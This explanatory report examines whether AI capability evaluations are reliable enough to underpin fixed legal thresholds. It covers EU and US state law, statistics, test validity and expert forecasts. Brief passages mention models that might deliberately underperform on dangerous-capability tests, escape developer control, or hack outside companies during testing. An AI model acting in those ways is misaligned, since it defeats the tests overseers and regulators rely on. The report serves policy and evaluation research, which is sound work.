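# When AI Evaluations Could Support Fixed Capability Thresholds in Law

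## Capability thresholds, compute thresholds and the laws in force

A capability threshold is a level of ability in an AI model at which some duty or safeguard begins to apply. In a common example, a model reaches the threshold when it can give someone without scientific training real help in making a biological weapon. AI companies have set such thresholds for themselves. Some lawmakers want fixed legal capability thresholds, which would put a stated measure and value into statute so that a test result would trigger a legal duty. Neither the European Union nor the three American states with laws on the most advanced models have enacted one. Their laws start from training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, and leave the measurement of dangerous abilities largely to the companies.

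### The basic terms

An evaluation is the whole procedure for measuring what a model can do: the tasks, the conditions under which the model attempts them, the scoring and the reporting. For example, to find out whether a model would help an amateur grow a dangerous virus, a laboratory might recruit forty people with no biology training, give half of them the model and the other half an ordinary search engine, and have virologists grade the plans that both groups write. A benchmark is only a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as 300 multiple-choice questions on laboratory technique with an answer key. Evaluators often use benchmarks, but a benchmark score means little until somebody has decided which tools the model may use, how many attempts to allow and what score should cause concern.

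A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. A training-compute threshold is a legal line drawn at a total number of these operations, and current law uses two totals, 10^25 and 10^26. A chip that performed 10^15 operations per second would need about 317 years to reach the first. Ten thousand such chips would need less than twelve days to reach the first and about 116 days to reach the second. The thresholds are amounts, not speeds, but even officials confuse the two. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the state's AI bill, gives the threshold in a predecessor bill as 10^26 operations "per second".

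A developer framework is a document in which an AI company sets its own capability thresholds and commits to some response when a model reaches them. A company might write that once a model can break into well-defended computer networks without human help, the company will release it only to vetted customers and guard its trained parameters against theft. In a purely voluntary framework, the same company picks the threshold, runs the evaluation and judges the result.

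### Two jobs for a threshold

A threshold in law can determine which developers the law covers or what a covered developer must do about a particular model. Pollution rules often use both kinds. The size of a plant determines whether the permit scheme covers it, and the measured concentration of a chemical in its outflow determines whether the owner has to install a filter.

A threshold that decides what a law covers should be easy to apply and knowable early, and if it includes a few harmless models, the result is mostly extra paperwork. But a threshold that decides whether a company may release a model has to be right about that model. There is no reason to expect one measure to do both well. Commenting on plans for California, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) made the related point in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that models and their risks vary, so different policies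 merit different inclusion criteria. In their example, a rule against algorithmic discrimination concerns a different set of systems and companies from a rule on frontier models.

Critics and defenders of compute thresholds are often addressing different questions, so both can be right. Critics who call compute a poor measure of danger are usually thinking of the decision about a particular model, while defenders who call it practical are usually thinking of which models the law should cover.

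### The EU AI Act: a capability test behind a compute presumption

The EU AI Act of 2024 puts extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition of systemic risk (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) also depends on capability, because the risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models.

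The EU AI Act classifies models by capability and uses compute as a stand-in, although people often describe it as a compute law. Under the first paragraph of the official text, in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model falls into the systemic-risk class if it is found to have high-impact capabilities using suitable technical methods, "including indicators and benchmarks", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Under the second paragraph, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, but a model below that threshold can still belong in the class.

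The European Commission's *Recital 111*, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles and guide their interpretation, defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". Because the most advanced models keep improving, a model whose abilities stay the same can meet this definition one year and fall well short of it the next. The definition also does not mention any dangerous act. Even a perfect measure of high-impact capabilities would therefore only rank models, without showing whether a model gives a novice real help with a weapon. Anyone who hopes to turn Article 51 into a fixed capability threshold has to address this limit of the definition as well as the quality of the tests.

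The recital calls training compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" according to the state of the art when the Act entered into force, and it calls the FLOP figure an "initial threshold". It says the figure should be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve, and supplemented with benchmarks and indicators of capability. It also sets a loose standard that thresholds, tools and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated systemic risk. How well compute meets that standard is disputed.

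*Article 52* of the EU AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the test, or after it becomes known that it will. Before a model exists, its provider can often tell from the training budget whether it will cross a compute threshold. Capability is harder to foresee, and Recital 111 acknowledges that the full range of a model's abilities may become clearer only after it reaches the market.

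Along with its notice, the provider may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risk. If the arguments fail, the model remains classified as having systemic risk. The Commission issued guidelines on this in July 2025. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) summarises them as requiring the provider to base its case on the model's capabilities. Evaluation results therefore already have a legal use in the EU, as evidence against the classification. Because a provider making this case benefits from low scores, the Commission has good reason to ask how hard the evaluators tried to draw out the model's full capabilities.

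The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, using the criteria in Annex XIII. *Annex XIII*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, begins with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set and the training compute. Recital 111 adds examples such as the number of users, the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can access. The Commission assesses these factors together, with no set passing score. A provider that objects to a designation can request a reassessment no sooner than six months later, and must give new reasons.

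The third paragraph of Article 51 matters most for the future of capability measurement. Under it, the Commission "shall" adopt delegated acts, which are legal measures it can make without reopening the whole Act, to amend the thresholds and to supplement benchmarks and indicators "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. This wording fits raising the FLOP figure or adding a benchmark alongside it. It is less clear whether the Commission could also use delegated acts to abolish the compute presumption, and a cautious Commission might want new legislation for that. The version consolidated to 27 July 2026 keeps the figure at 10^25 and shows no change to Article 51 from the Digital Omnibus, the package that amended other parts of the Act. A study in the EU's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* offers at least a candidate for the benchmark, proposing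 a way to identify high-impact capabilities from a set of existing benchmarks.

These rules only determine which models are covered. The provider of a covered model must assess and mitigate the systemic risks, but no article fixes a score at which a particular safeguard becomes compulsory. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the providers' duties. They include requests for access to a model for evaluations, orders to mitigate risks, fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and requests to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (European Commission, 2026). Under an implementing regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, each decision on access must specify the technical means, the conditions and the time limit. The Commission's AI Office says its first choice is technical dialogue with providers and that it holds these powers in reserve. An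 official evaluation could therefore lead to an order about a particular model, but the Commission would decide by judging the whole case.

### California's SB 53: a compute line and the developer's own thresholds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, ten times the European figure. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Because compute is the definition itself rather than the basis for a presumption that a developer could rebut, a model's capability does not affect whether the statute covers it. A developer counts as a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26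 operations.

SB 53 also sets a revenue threshold. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. All frontier developers must publish a basic transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Large ones must also write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, which is SB 53's term for a developer framework.

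The statute defines the harm that the framework must address. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The developer decides the level of capability at which such a risk arises. It must describe how it defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, how it applies mitigations based on those assessments, and how it reviews the assessments and mitigations before deploying a model.

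California has put capability thresholds into law but lets companies decide what they are. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures. A company can also change its thresholds, but it must publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days. Still, a company must follow its framework once it is published. The statute forbids materially false statements about compliance with the framework, and the National Law Review puts the maximum civil penalty at $1 million per violation.

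In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described an earlier version that would have required developers to disclose when a model exceeded one of their own capability thresholds. The enacted text instead requires large developers to summarise their risk assessments and the results, and these summaries may or may not show that a model has crossed a threshold. The final negotiations also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers.

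The legislature created an annual review in place of that power. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether and how to change the definitions that set the law's scope (a frontier model, a frontier developer, a large frontier developer). The department can only recommend changes. Changing the 10^26 threshold requires a new statute, whereas the European Commission can change its own threshold itself. According to the department's page, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the review must consider outside input, the thresholds in other laws and standards, whether a developer can tell before training or deployment that the law will apply, how simple that determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it.

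Those last considerations favour compute, because a developer can estimate a FLOP count in advance and an outsider who knows the hardware can check it roughly, whereas a capability score exists only after somebody has trained and tested the model. To make up for these disadvantages, capability scores would have to identify dangerous models much better than compute does. The legislature acknowledged the weakness of choosing compute when it wrote in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. Switching to capability would not end the need for updates, however. Arnold and Bernardo, in comments published by the Institute for Law & AI (2025), warned that discrete, quantitative thresholds are particularly likely to become obsolete, and this applies to benchmark scores as well as FLOP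 counts.

The department took public comments until the end of May 2026. In August, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an official State of California tracker, showed that no report had been filed yet.

### New York, Illinois and the federal question

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) uses the same compute and revenue cutoffs and also relies on thresholds set by the developer, but it lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services make rules. Illinois also adopted both cutoffs. It became the first state to require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and its own framework, but does not have to judge whether the framework's thresholds are sensible.

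SB 53 is in force. New York's governor signed the final amendments to the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois act, signed on 6 July 2026, takes effect on the same day, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2028 as the start of the framework and audit duties.

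Congress could still override all three. President Trump had ordered the Justice Department to challenge burdensome state AI laws, but AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* found no sign by June 2026 that the administration had taken a state to court. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on a Senate draft that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models. Blocking unsafe models requires some test of what is unsafe, so the draft would make the measurement problem more pressing. In November, CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* (2026) reported that the governor was still calling for a federal framework.

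For now, the European Commission can add benchmarks to Article 51 whenever it finds them necessary, and California's legislators will receive new advice on their definitions every year. Neither law sets a date for introducing thresholds based on measured capability, and the nearest thing to a standard of proof is the phrase about strong predictors in Recital 111. How reliable an evaluation must be can depend on its legal use. A benchmark that only supports a rebuttable presumption can be wrong fairly often without much harm, but frequent errors would do more harm if a score could stop a release by itself.

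## What a test must achieve before a law can rest on it

Recital 111 leaves open how strong its "strong predictors" must be, and a forecast that evaluations will be "ready" by some year is just as vague. Two forecasters could both be right and still seem to disagree if one means that laboratories will soon agree on a score and the other doubts that anyone can rule out abilities that the testers failed to find.

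For a fixed legal capability threshold, a test is ready when it meets four conditions:

- Independent laboratories that follow one written procedure get the same score, within a margin stated in advance.
- The score predicts the harmful ability that the law is about.
- The procedure puts an upper bound on what the model could do with better elicitation, meaning better prompts, tools or further training.
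- The test keeps its meaning for longer than it takes to amend the law.

A test for hacking might be ready years before one for biological weapons, so a useful forecast specifies the harm as well as the condition the test must meet.

### Sampling error near the line

Some of the disagreement between laboratories is plain statistics. Suppose a law imposes a duty on any model that scores 60% or more on a test of 200 questions. Those questions are a sample from a much larger pool that the evaluators could have written, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard error, the typical size of this chance variation, for questions with right or wrong answers:

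SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For a model whose true score is 62% on a 200-question test, the standard error is √(0.62 × 0.38 / 200), or 3.4 percentage points. The legal line is two points below the true score, or 0.58 standard errors. If results follow a normal curve, the model would score below the line about 28% of the time despite belonging above it.

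A longer test helps, but slowly. Cutting that 28% to 5% takes about 1,600 questions (1.645² × 0.62 × 0.38 / 0.02²), because the two-point gap has to equal 1.645 standard errors. A stricter standard would let a regulator act only when it is 95% confident that a model is above the line. To be able to act 95% of the time against a model whose true score is 62%, the regulator would then need about 6,400 questions.

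The same arithmetic limits how closely two laboratories can agree. Suppose each draws its own 200 questions from the pool and tests the same model, which would answer 62% of the pool correctly. Their scores will differ by chance, but by no more than 9.5 points in 95% of cases. With 1,600 questions each, that limit falls to 3.4 points. Even flawless laboratories using tests of that size could not reliably meet a legal requirement to agree within two points.

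These figures assume that the questions are independent, but often they are not. Reading tests include several questions about the same passage, and a model that misreads the passage will get most of them wrong. On one such benchmark, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the one that assumes independence. If the standard error on the 200-question test were also three times as large, the 62% model would fall below the line about 42% of the time.

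Evaluators can recover some precision by asking the model each question several times and averaging the answers. In an example where difficulty ranges evenly from impossible to trivial, Miller shows that two answers per question cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third. More repeats can never cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

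A legislature could remove that remaining error by naming a fixed set of questions in the law. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US government's standards agency, separates a model's accuracy on a fixed set from its accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. On the first measure, the choice of questions no longer counts as error, and enough repeated runs could measure the score almost exactly. But the law would then regulate performance on those particular questions, although the danger comes from the underlying ability. NIST found that the two measures can give different results, with some pairs of models differing significantly on the fixed set but not across the wider universe.

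### Who bears the error

Adding more test questions cannot settle the result for a model whose true capability is exactly at the legal threshold. *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (2026) proves this for factory approvals, where the chance of passing approaches one half as the sample grows if the true value equals the limit. The usual remedy is a guard band, a margin between the legal limit and the measured value that triggers action. Its width can shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size.

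On the 200-question test, a guard band of 1.645 standard errors is about 5.7 points wide, and the law could put it on either side of the 60% line. The choice changes the outcome for models just above and just below the line a great deal:

| Measured score at which the duty applies | Chance of missing a model with a true score of 62% | Chance of catching a model with a true score of 58% |
|---|---|---|
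| 54.3% | 1% | 86% |
| 60% | 28% | 28% |
| 65.7% | 86% | 1% |

*Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), defines a risk for each of the two kinds of mistake. Consumer's risk is the chance of accepting an item that breaks the limit, and producer's risk is the chance of rejecting one that meets it. With AI models, the public bears the consumer's risk, since a dangerous model that passes the test can go without the safeguards it needs. The developer bears the producer's risk, since it may pay for unnecessary safeguards or delay a release without need.

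Traffic police allow for measurement error in the driver's favor. In OIML's example, a radar gun has a standard uncertainty of 2% and the speed limit is 100 km/h, so an officer who wants to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding has to wait for a reading of about 107 km/h before writing a ticket. METR (2024), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous autonomous abilities, applies the margin against the developer in its example protocol. A developer that needs 95% confidence that its model is below a threshold must run more tests until the whole confidence interval lies below it, or else treat the model as above it.

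Statistics cannot settle whether to follow the police officer's approach or METR's. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) describes setting the acceptable failure rate as a normative decision for the public authority, comparable to aviation's standard of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that people differ on whether they would rather accept needless audits or missed dangers. A statute that specifies only "60%" leaves this choice to whoever writes the test protocol.

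### From a score to a danger

A test can be perfectly repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) proposes minimum levels of agreement for evaluations but warns that they may turn into compliance checkboxes, because meeting them only makes a score interpretable. A test also needs validity, the degree to which it measures the ability it is named for. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, states that a high score on a test with low validity may be irrelevant or even misleading.

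Validity is unusually hard to establish for tests of dangerous abilities, because nobody can run the real task. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the standard example, in which evaluators check whether a model helps an amateur pass a multiple-choice test on synthesising a pathogen, since they cannot watch the amateur build a bioweapon with its help.

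The standard a proxy test must meet depends on how the law uses it. A low score clears a model only if success on the test is necessary for doing the harm, and a high score shows danger only if success is sufficient, which is much harder to establish with a multiple-choice test. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports the researcher Righetti's view that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but a model that can answer biology questions may be no use to a would-be weapon maker.

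Barnett and Thiergart (2024) are less willing to trust low scores. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risk from AI, and their paper, *Declare and Justify*, lists the assumptions behind the claim that a model is safe because it did badly on a test. For a model that already exists, there are three: that the evaluators have thought of every relevant route to harm, that the test tasks are valid, meaning a model that fails them cannot do the dangerous thing some other way, and that the evaluators have drawn out the model's full abilities.

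How well a developer could defend these assumptions depends on the kind of harm. For misuse by people, Barnett and Thiergart think all three may be justifiable, at least if evaluators understand the attackers and have better access to the model than the attackers will, such as a version without safety training that evaluators can train further. For harm by a model acting on its own, they see no clear way to justify assuming that the tasks are valid or that elicitation is complete. Such a model might find ways to cause harm that no human had noticed, or deliberately underperform on the test.

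Forecasts about the next model need seven assumptions. Developers usually look for precursor abilities, milder ones that they expect to appear before the dangerous one. For that to work:

- the list of threats covers those that the next generation of models will make possible;
- the test tasks measure the precursor abilities;
- the dangerous ability cannot appear without the precursors;
- evaluators elicit the precursors fully;
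- enough extra training compute separates precursor from danger for a test to fall in between;
- evaluators track everything that raises capability, including data and algorithms as well as compute;
- their forecasts from those inputs are accurate.

Barnett and Thiergart thought tracking the inputs was feasible if developers report honestly. They found no rigorous way to show that precursor capabilities must come first, or that the gap is wide enough. These assumptions matter to any law that sets its threshold early to leave time to react.

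Their remedy is for developers to publish and justify each assumption, and for outside experts to review them. Regulation could halt development if an evaluation finds unacceptable danger or if the justifications are inadequate. The disclosure requirement seems easy to adopt and would improve any of the laws now in force. The halt rule is far more drastic than it looks, because its proposers believe that developers cannot currently justify several of the assumptions. Applied strictly to high-risk systems, it would stop their development regardless of their scores.

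Better statistics do little to correct poor elicitation. Testing a model on ten thousand questions with a poor prompt gives a very precise underestimate of its abilities. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that if a claim about a model's abilities omits how the testers elicited them, it describes only one testing configuration. METR proposes checking whether another team could rapidly and predictably improve the model's performance on the test tasks. If so, the score is too low to use.

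*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) answers Barnett and Thiergart by treating every result as a lower bound and keeping a conservative margin. That is sensible, but someone has to set the size of the margin. According to Google DeepMind, developers set theirs in months or in "effective compute" (training compute adjusted for better algorithms), then pick a test result that should mean the model is still that far from danger. Any laboratory can check the formula behind a sampling margin, but an elicitation margin depends on a guess about techniques that nobody has invented yet, so a developer could contest it in court with some force.

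### How long a test has to last

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which an expert group wrote for the state's governor, says thresholds must be easy to update to avoid ossifying. How long a test must stay meaningful therefore depends on who can change it. If only a legislature can, and it needs two years, a test that loses its meaning after one year leaves the law without a valid measure for the second. If an agency could replace the test in three months, the test would not need to last nearly as long.

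A fixed threshold can still work after a test saturates, meaning that the best models all score near the ceiling. If every new model scores 95% and the threshold is 60%, the law correctly treats them all as above it. But if 60% turns out to be too low, the test can no longer show where a better threshold should be. Leaked questions undermine a threshold more directly, because a model that has seen the answers can pass it without having the ability.

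The way a test is scored can make the test last longer. METR's protocol sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person, from a few minutes to 256 hours, with tasks at each level taking four times as long as those at the level before. The evaluator averages the model's success rates within each level, adds the averages to get a total, L, and converts L into a time horizon of 4^L / 60 hours. A model that succeeds on 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of tasks at the five easiest levels, and on none at the two hardest, has a total of 3.34 and a horizon of about 1.7 hours.

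Each level carries the same weight however many tasks it contains, so evaluators should be able to add tasks or replace leaked ones without changing a model's expected score. A law could then set the threshold in hours and let an agency choose the tasks. METR had not verified the scale by experiment when it published the protocol. It also conceded that human working time is not a great measure of how hard a task is for a model, or of how dangerous the ability is.

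### Gaps in testing and late detection

Even with valid tests, evaluators will detect a threshold crossing late if they have too few tests at the right level. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this delay mathematically. In the model, danger is measured on a single scale from 0 to 10, and the true danger of the newest AI system rises by one unit per period. Evaluators cannot see the true level, so they estimate it as the highest level at which any test has detected danger. Because the model allows no false alarms, this estimate can never be too high.

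The quality of testing enters as a detection rate, k, which can differ along the scale. Where k is constant, the chance that evaluators have missed the crossing of a threshold T by the time true danger has reached y is

P(missed) = e^(−k(y − T))

This probability shrinks as the system moves further past the threshold, because the system has had a chance to trip more tests. The estimate of danger also lags behind the actual danger, by a gap that settles at about 1/k.

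Bova and colleagues set the threshold at 5 and compared strong testing with testing a quarter as sensitive. Their results match detection rates of 2 for strong testing and 0.5 for weak testing. One unit past the threshold, strong testing has missed the crossing 14% of the time and weak testing 61%. The average delay before detection is 0.5 periods with strong testing and 1.5 with weak testing. Weak testing also has just under a 10% chance of not detecting the crossing before the scale ends.

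Bova and colleagues then cut the detection rate to 0.1 for all dangers above level 6, as if evaluators had run out of money for harder tests. The chance of missing the crossing rose to about 10% for the strong programme and 40% for the weak one. The weak programme's average delay fell from 1.5 periods to 1.27, because the average counts only detected crossings and many that had been detected late were now missed. A regulator that judged its testers by average delay would therefore have seen an improvement. When they raised the threshold into the thinly tested range above level 6, both programmes missed the crossing more than 80% of the time.

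A legal line therefore needs good tests both above and below it. If a suite's hardest tasks are right at the line, evaluators get one chance to notice a crossing, whereas harder tasks give them further chances as models improve. But spending the whole budget on harder tasks would leave few tests at lower levels, so nobody would see dangerous capabilities approaching the line and the government would have no time to prepare. Bova and colleagues recommend splitting a fixed budget between tests near the current frontier and more severe ones. They also expect competition to reduce the money and time that developers give to testing, just as the dangers become harder to test for.

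The model's numbers are illustrative. Bova and colleagues looked at real evaluations by METR and by Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, and concluded that inferring detection rates from them was too difficult for now. The model also simplifies by treating danger as one-dimensional and leaving out false alarms. It does establish that a clean record near a threshold means little until someone has estimated how likely the tests were to detect a crossing.

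### Imperfect measures in other laws

Legislators could fairly object that these requirements hold AI tests to a higher standard than the law applies to other measures. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* finds thresholds in nearly every field of policy and calls them imperfect proxies, since most risks vary continuously. US law gives banks extra supervision at $250 billion in assets, and EU law does the same for online platforms at 45 million monthly users. The bank threshold doesn't imply that a bank with $249 billion is safe. *Bounding the Black Box* points out that speed limits also come with an accident rate that society has accepted.

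The bank and platform thresholds show that a legal threshold need not be perfect, but they mainly decide who gets closer attention. The California report also cites the US limit on lead in children's products, 100 parts per million, which is a better precedent for a ban because a test result can keep a product off the market. Lead tests and AI benchmarks both have error bars, but validity is a much bigger problem for the benchmarks, because they measure answers that stand in for an ability, while a lead test measures the harmful substance itself.

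An imperfect score can still be good enough to trigger further scrutiny. Food inspectors use imperfect measurements this way when they screen animals for the banned steroid nandrolone. In OIML's example, the limit is 2.00 micrograms per litre, and a reading of 2.37 or more makes a sample suspect. Suspect samples go through a confirmation procedure, so a false alarm leads to a second test. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) proposes a similar sequence for AI, in which training compute is the first filter and capability thresholds determine which safeguards a model needs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) adds that capability is also an imperfect proxy for risk, though a closer one than compute.

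A benchmark could also serve as a first filter. METR designed its protocol for a small team with a few million dollars and about a month, which gives a rough idea of what a false alarm would cost if it led only to a fuller evaluation. A mistaken ban could keep a developer's product off the market entirely. A dangerous model that passes the filter may never get the fuller evaluation, but the law can reduce such misses by setting a low trigger when false alarms are inexpensive. In the 200-question example, acting at 54.3% flags most harmless models near the line and misses only 1% of models at 62%. That trade-off may be reasonable for a rule that requires further scrutiny, but it would be clearly unreasonable for a release ban.

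A test used in a rule on release must meet all four conditions. If a high score bans a model, it matters most that the score predicts real harm. If a low score permits release, the limit on how much better elicitation could raise the score matters most, because the public is relying on the model not having abilities that testers missed. The *International Agreements on AI Safety* review describes a dispute over the burden of proof, in which Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to prove a model dangerous, while Miotti and Wasil want developers to supply affirmative evidence of safety, as in other high-risk sectors. A rule that only triggers further scrutiny partly avoids this dispute, because it requires a closer examination of the model without deciding whether it is safe.

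Retesting after a model crosses a threshold needs its own rules. METR thought that crossing a cautious threshold should often lead to a pause and better evaluations before anyone pays for expensive safeguards. But it recognized that a developer under pressure to release could design the new evaluations to produce the result it wants. METR therefore proposed that independent experts and, where possible, the public rigorously scrutinize the new tests.

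## What researchers, evaluators and safety institutes have predicted

People who build and run AI evaluations seldom name a year by which a law could rely on those evaluations. More often they list what is missing or say whether tests are catching up with models. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, wrote in a request for proposals with a deadline of 1 April 2025 that capability evaluations were "not on track for the role they are expected to play". Apollo Research's *We Need A ‘Science of Evals’* (2024) had described evaluation as a young field that would have to mature before laws could depend on it.

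Later statements were more specific. In *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025) spoke as METR's policy director about tests that models would soon outgrow. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) dealt with how quickly benchmarks go out of date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the evidence with guidance from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations.

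In August 2026, Taylor (2026), the founder of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a warning in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Cotra (2026), a researcher who had worked on a METR investigation, published the essay *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Of the three, only Amodei gave a timeframe in years.

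| Forecaster | Claim | Horizon | Condition of readiness | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, January 2024 | Evaluation must become a mature science before it is "ready for law" | None given. Decades, if its comparison with aviation is literal (inference) | Agreement between laboratories, link to real harm, bound on elicitation | Researchers have published better statistical methods, but testing before release has become harder |
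| Open Philanthropy, early 2025 | Evaluations are not on track for their expected role | None given. Funded projects would end between late 2025 and mid-2027 (inference) | Link to real harm, bound on elicitation, lifespan of the test | Models had outgrown many hacking benchmarks by July 2026 |
| Painter, February 2025 | It will get harder to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability | Models might "soon" saturate eight-hour tasks | Bound on elicitation, lifespan | During 2025 several companies could not rule out that new models would help novices build biological weapons |
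| *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, March 2025 | Static benchmarks lose much of their use soon after they appear | A few months | Lifespan | Evaluators are building harder versions of existing tests |
| Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | Reliable testing before release has become harder | None given | Link to real harm, bound on elicitation | Models from three developers hacked outside companies during tests, according to disclosures that summer |
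| Taylor, August 2026 | The gap between what models can do and what anyone can check is widening, but public, standardised tools could close it | None given | Agreement between laboratories | Too early to judge |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Broader evaluations, checked against a model's internal workings, could bring a lot of progress | One to two years | Link to real harm, bound on elicitation | Too early to judge |
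| Cotra, September 2026 | The field lacks the prerequisites for discussing standards on loss of control | "Currently" | Link to real harm | Too early to judge |

Open Philanthropy's time horizon is inferred from its budget, in which it expected to give each project between $200,000 and $5 million over six months to two years. Those periods show when it hoped to have research results. They are probably not a forecast that legislators could use the results by 2027.

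### Why Open Philanthropy thought evaluations were off track

Open Philanthropy's concern began with "if-then commitments", the promises central to developer frameworks, such as pausing the training of more powerful models once a system reaches a capability threshold. People who expect little from AI can accept such a promise as readily as people who expect a lot, because it requires little until a model crosses the threshold. Painter recommends these commitments for the same reason. They avoid an argument about how fast AI will advance, but they depend on measuring whether a model has crossed the threshold.

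Open Philanthropy thought the existing tests were too easy and too far removed from actual harm. It cited LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills, on which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had matched or beaten human performance in two of the five categories. But LAB-Bench does not directly test whether a model could help with a biology project from beginning to end. The hardest tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, take people days, but Cybench also does not test whether a model can find the most valuable kind of security flaw, one that the software's maker does not know about.

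The funder therefore wanted tests that could "rule in" a danger, meaning that a high score would be compelling evidence that the model could cause serious harm. It specified that the tasks should challenge the world's best specialists for days or longer, include the most difficult steps in a given threat, and make the model work out the sequence of steps itself. It also wanted evaluators to keep some questions private and document the prompts, tools and further training they used.

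Its list of unanswered research questions included how to set a clear, measurable threshold for the minimum capability sufficient to enable serious harm. A legislator would need that number to write a fixed capability threshold into law. Other open questions were how to quantify elicitation effort, and which advances in prompting or tools should require evaluators to retest a released model. A statute could leave the retesting question to an agency, but it could hardly do without a way to quantify elicitation effort.

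Open Philanthropy also expected outside evaluators to have more trouble getting access to models as developers tightened security. It hoped for methods that would let a developer prove a test result without handing over the model, and for versions in which the developer would not see the test either, but it thought these would take significant breakthroughs. In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a trial of a similar method. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) described evaluations inside cryptographically secure environments. If the method works at scale, a government could more easily trust a score from a model it cannot inspect, although the test questions would be no better at predicting harm.

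Later reporting supports the other complaint, about saturation. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that many frontier models scored so highly on routine hacking tests that developers and outside evaluators struggled to measure their abilities. Cisco had written its own benchmark because it had no better way to measure its new security models. Its chief AI scientist, Amin Karbasi, said that if every model scores 95%, the companies may be training on the benchmark.

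### Apollo's comparison with aviation

Apollo Research divides the growth of a technical field into three stages. In a nascent field, researchers are still defining terms and trying out procedures. In a maturing field, companies, academics and officials informally agree on good practice, but the agreement is not firm enough to support comprehensive laws. A mature field has formal standards and statistical estimates of confidence. It is "ready for law" when people widely agree on the techniques and everyone knows what follows from a given result.

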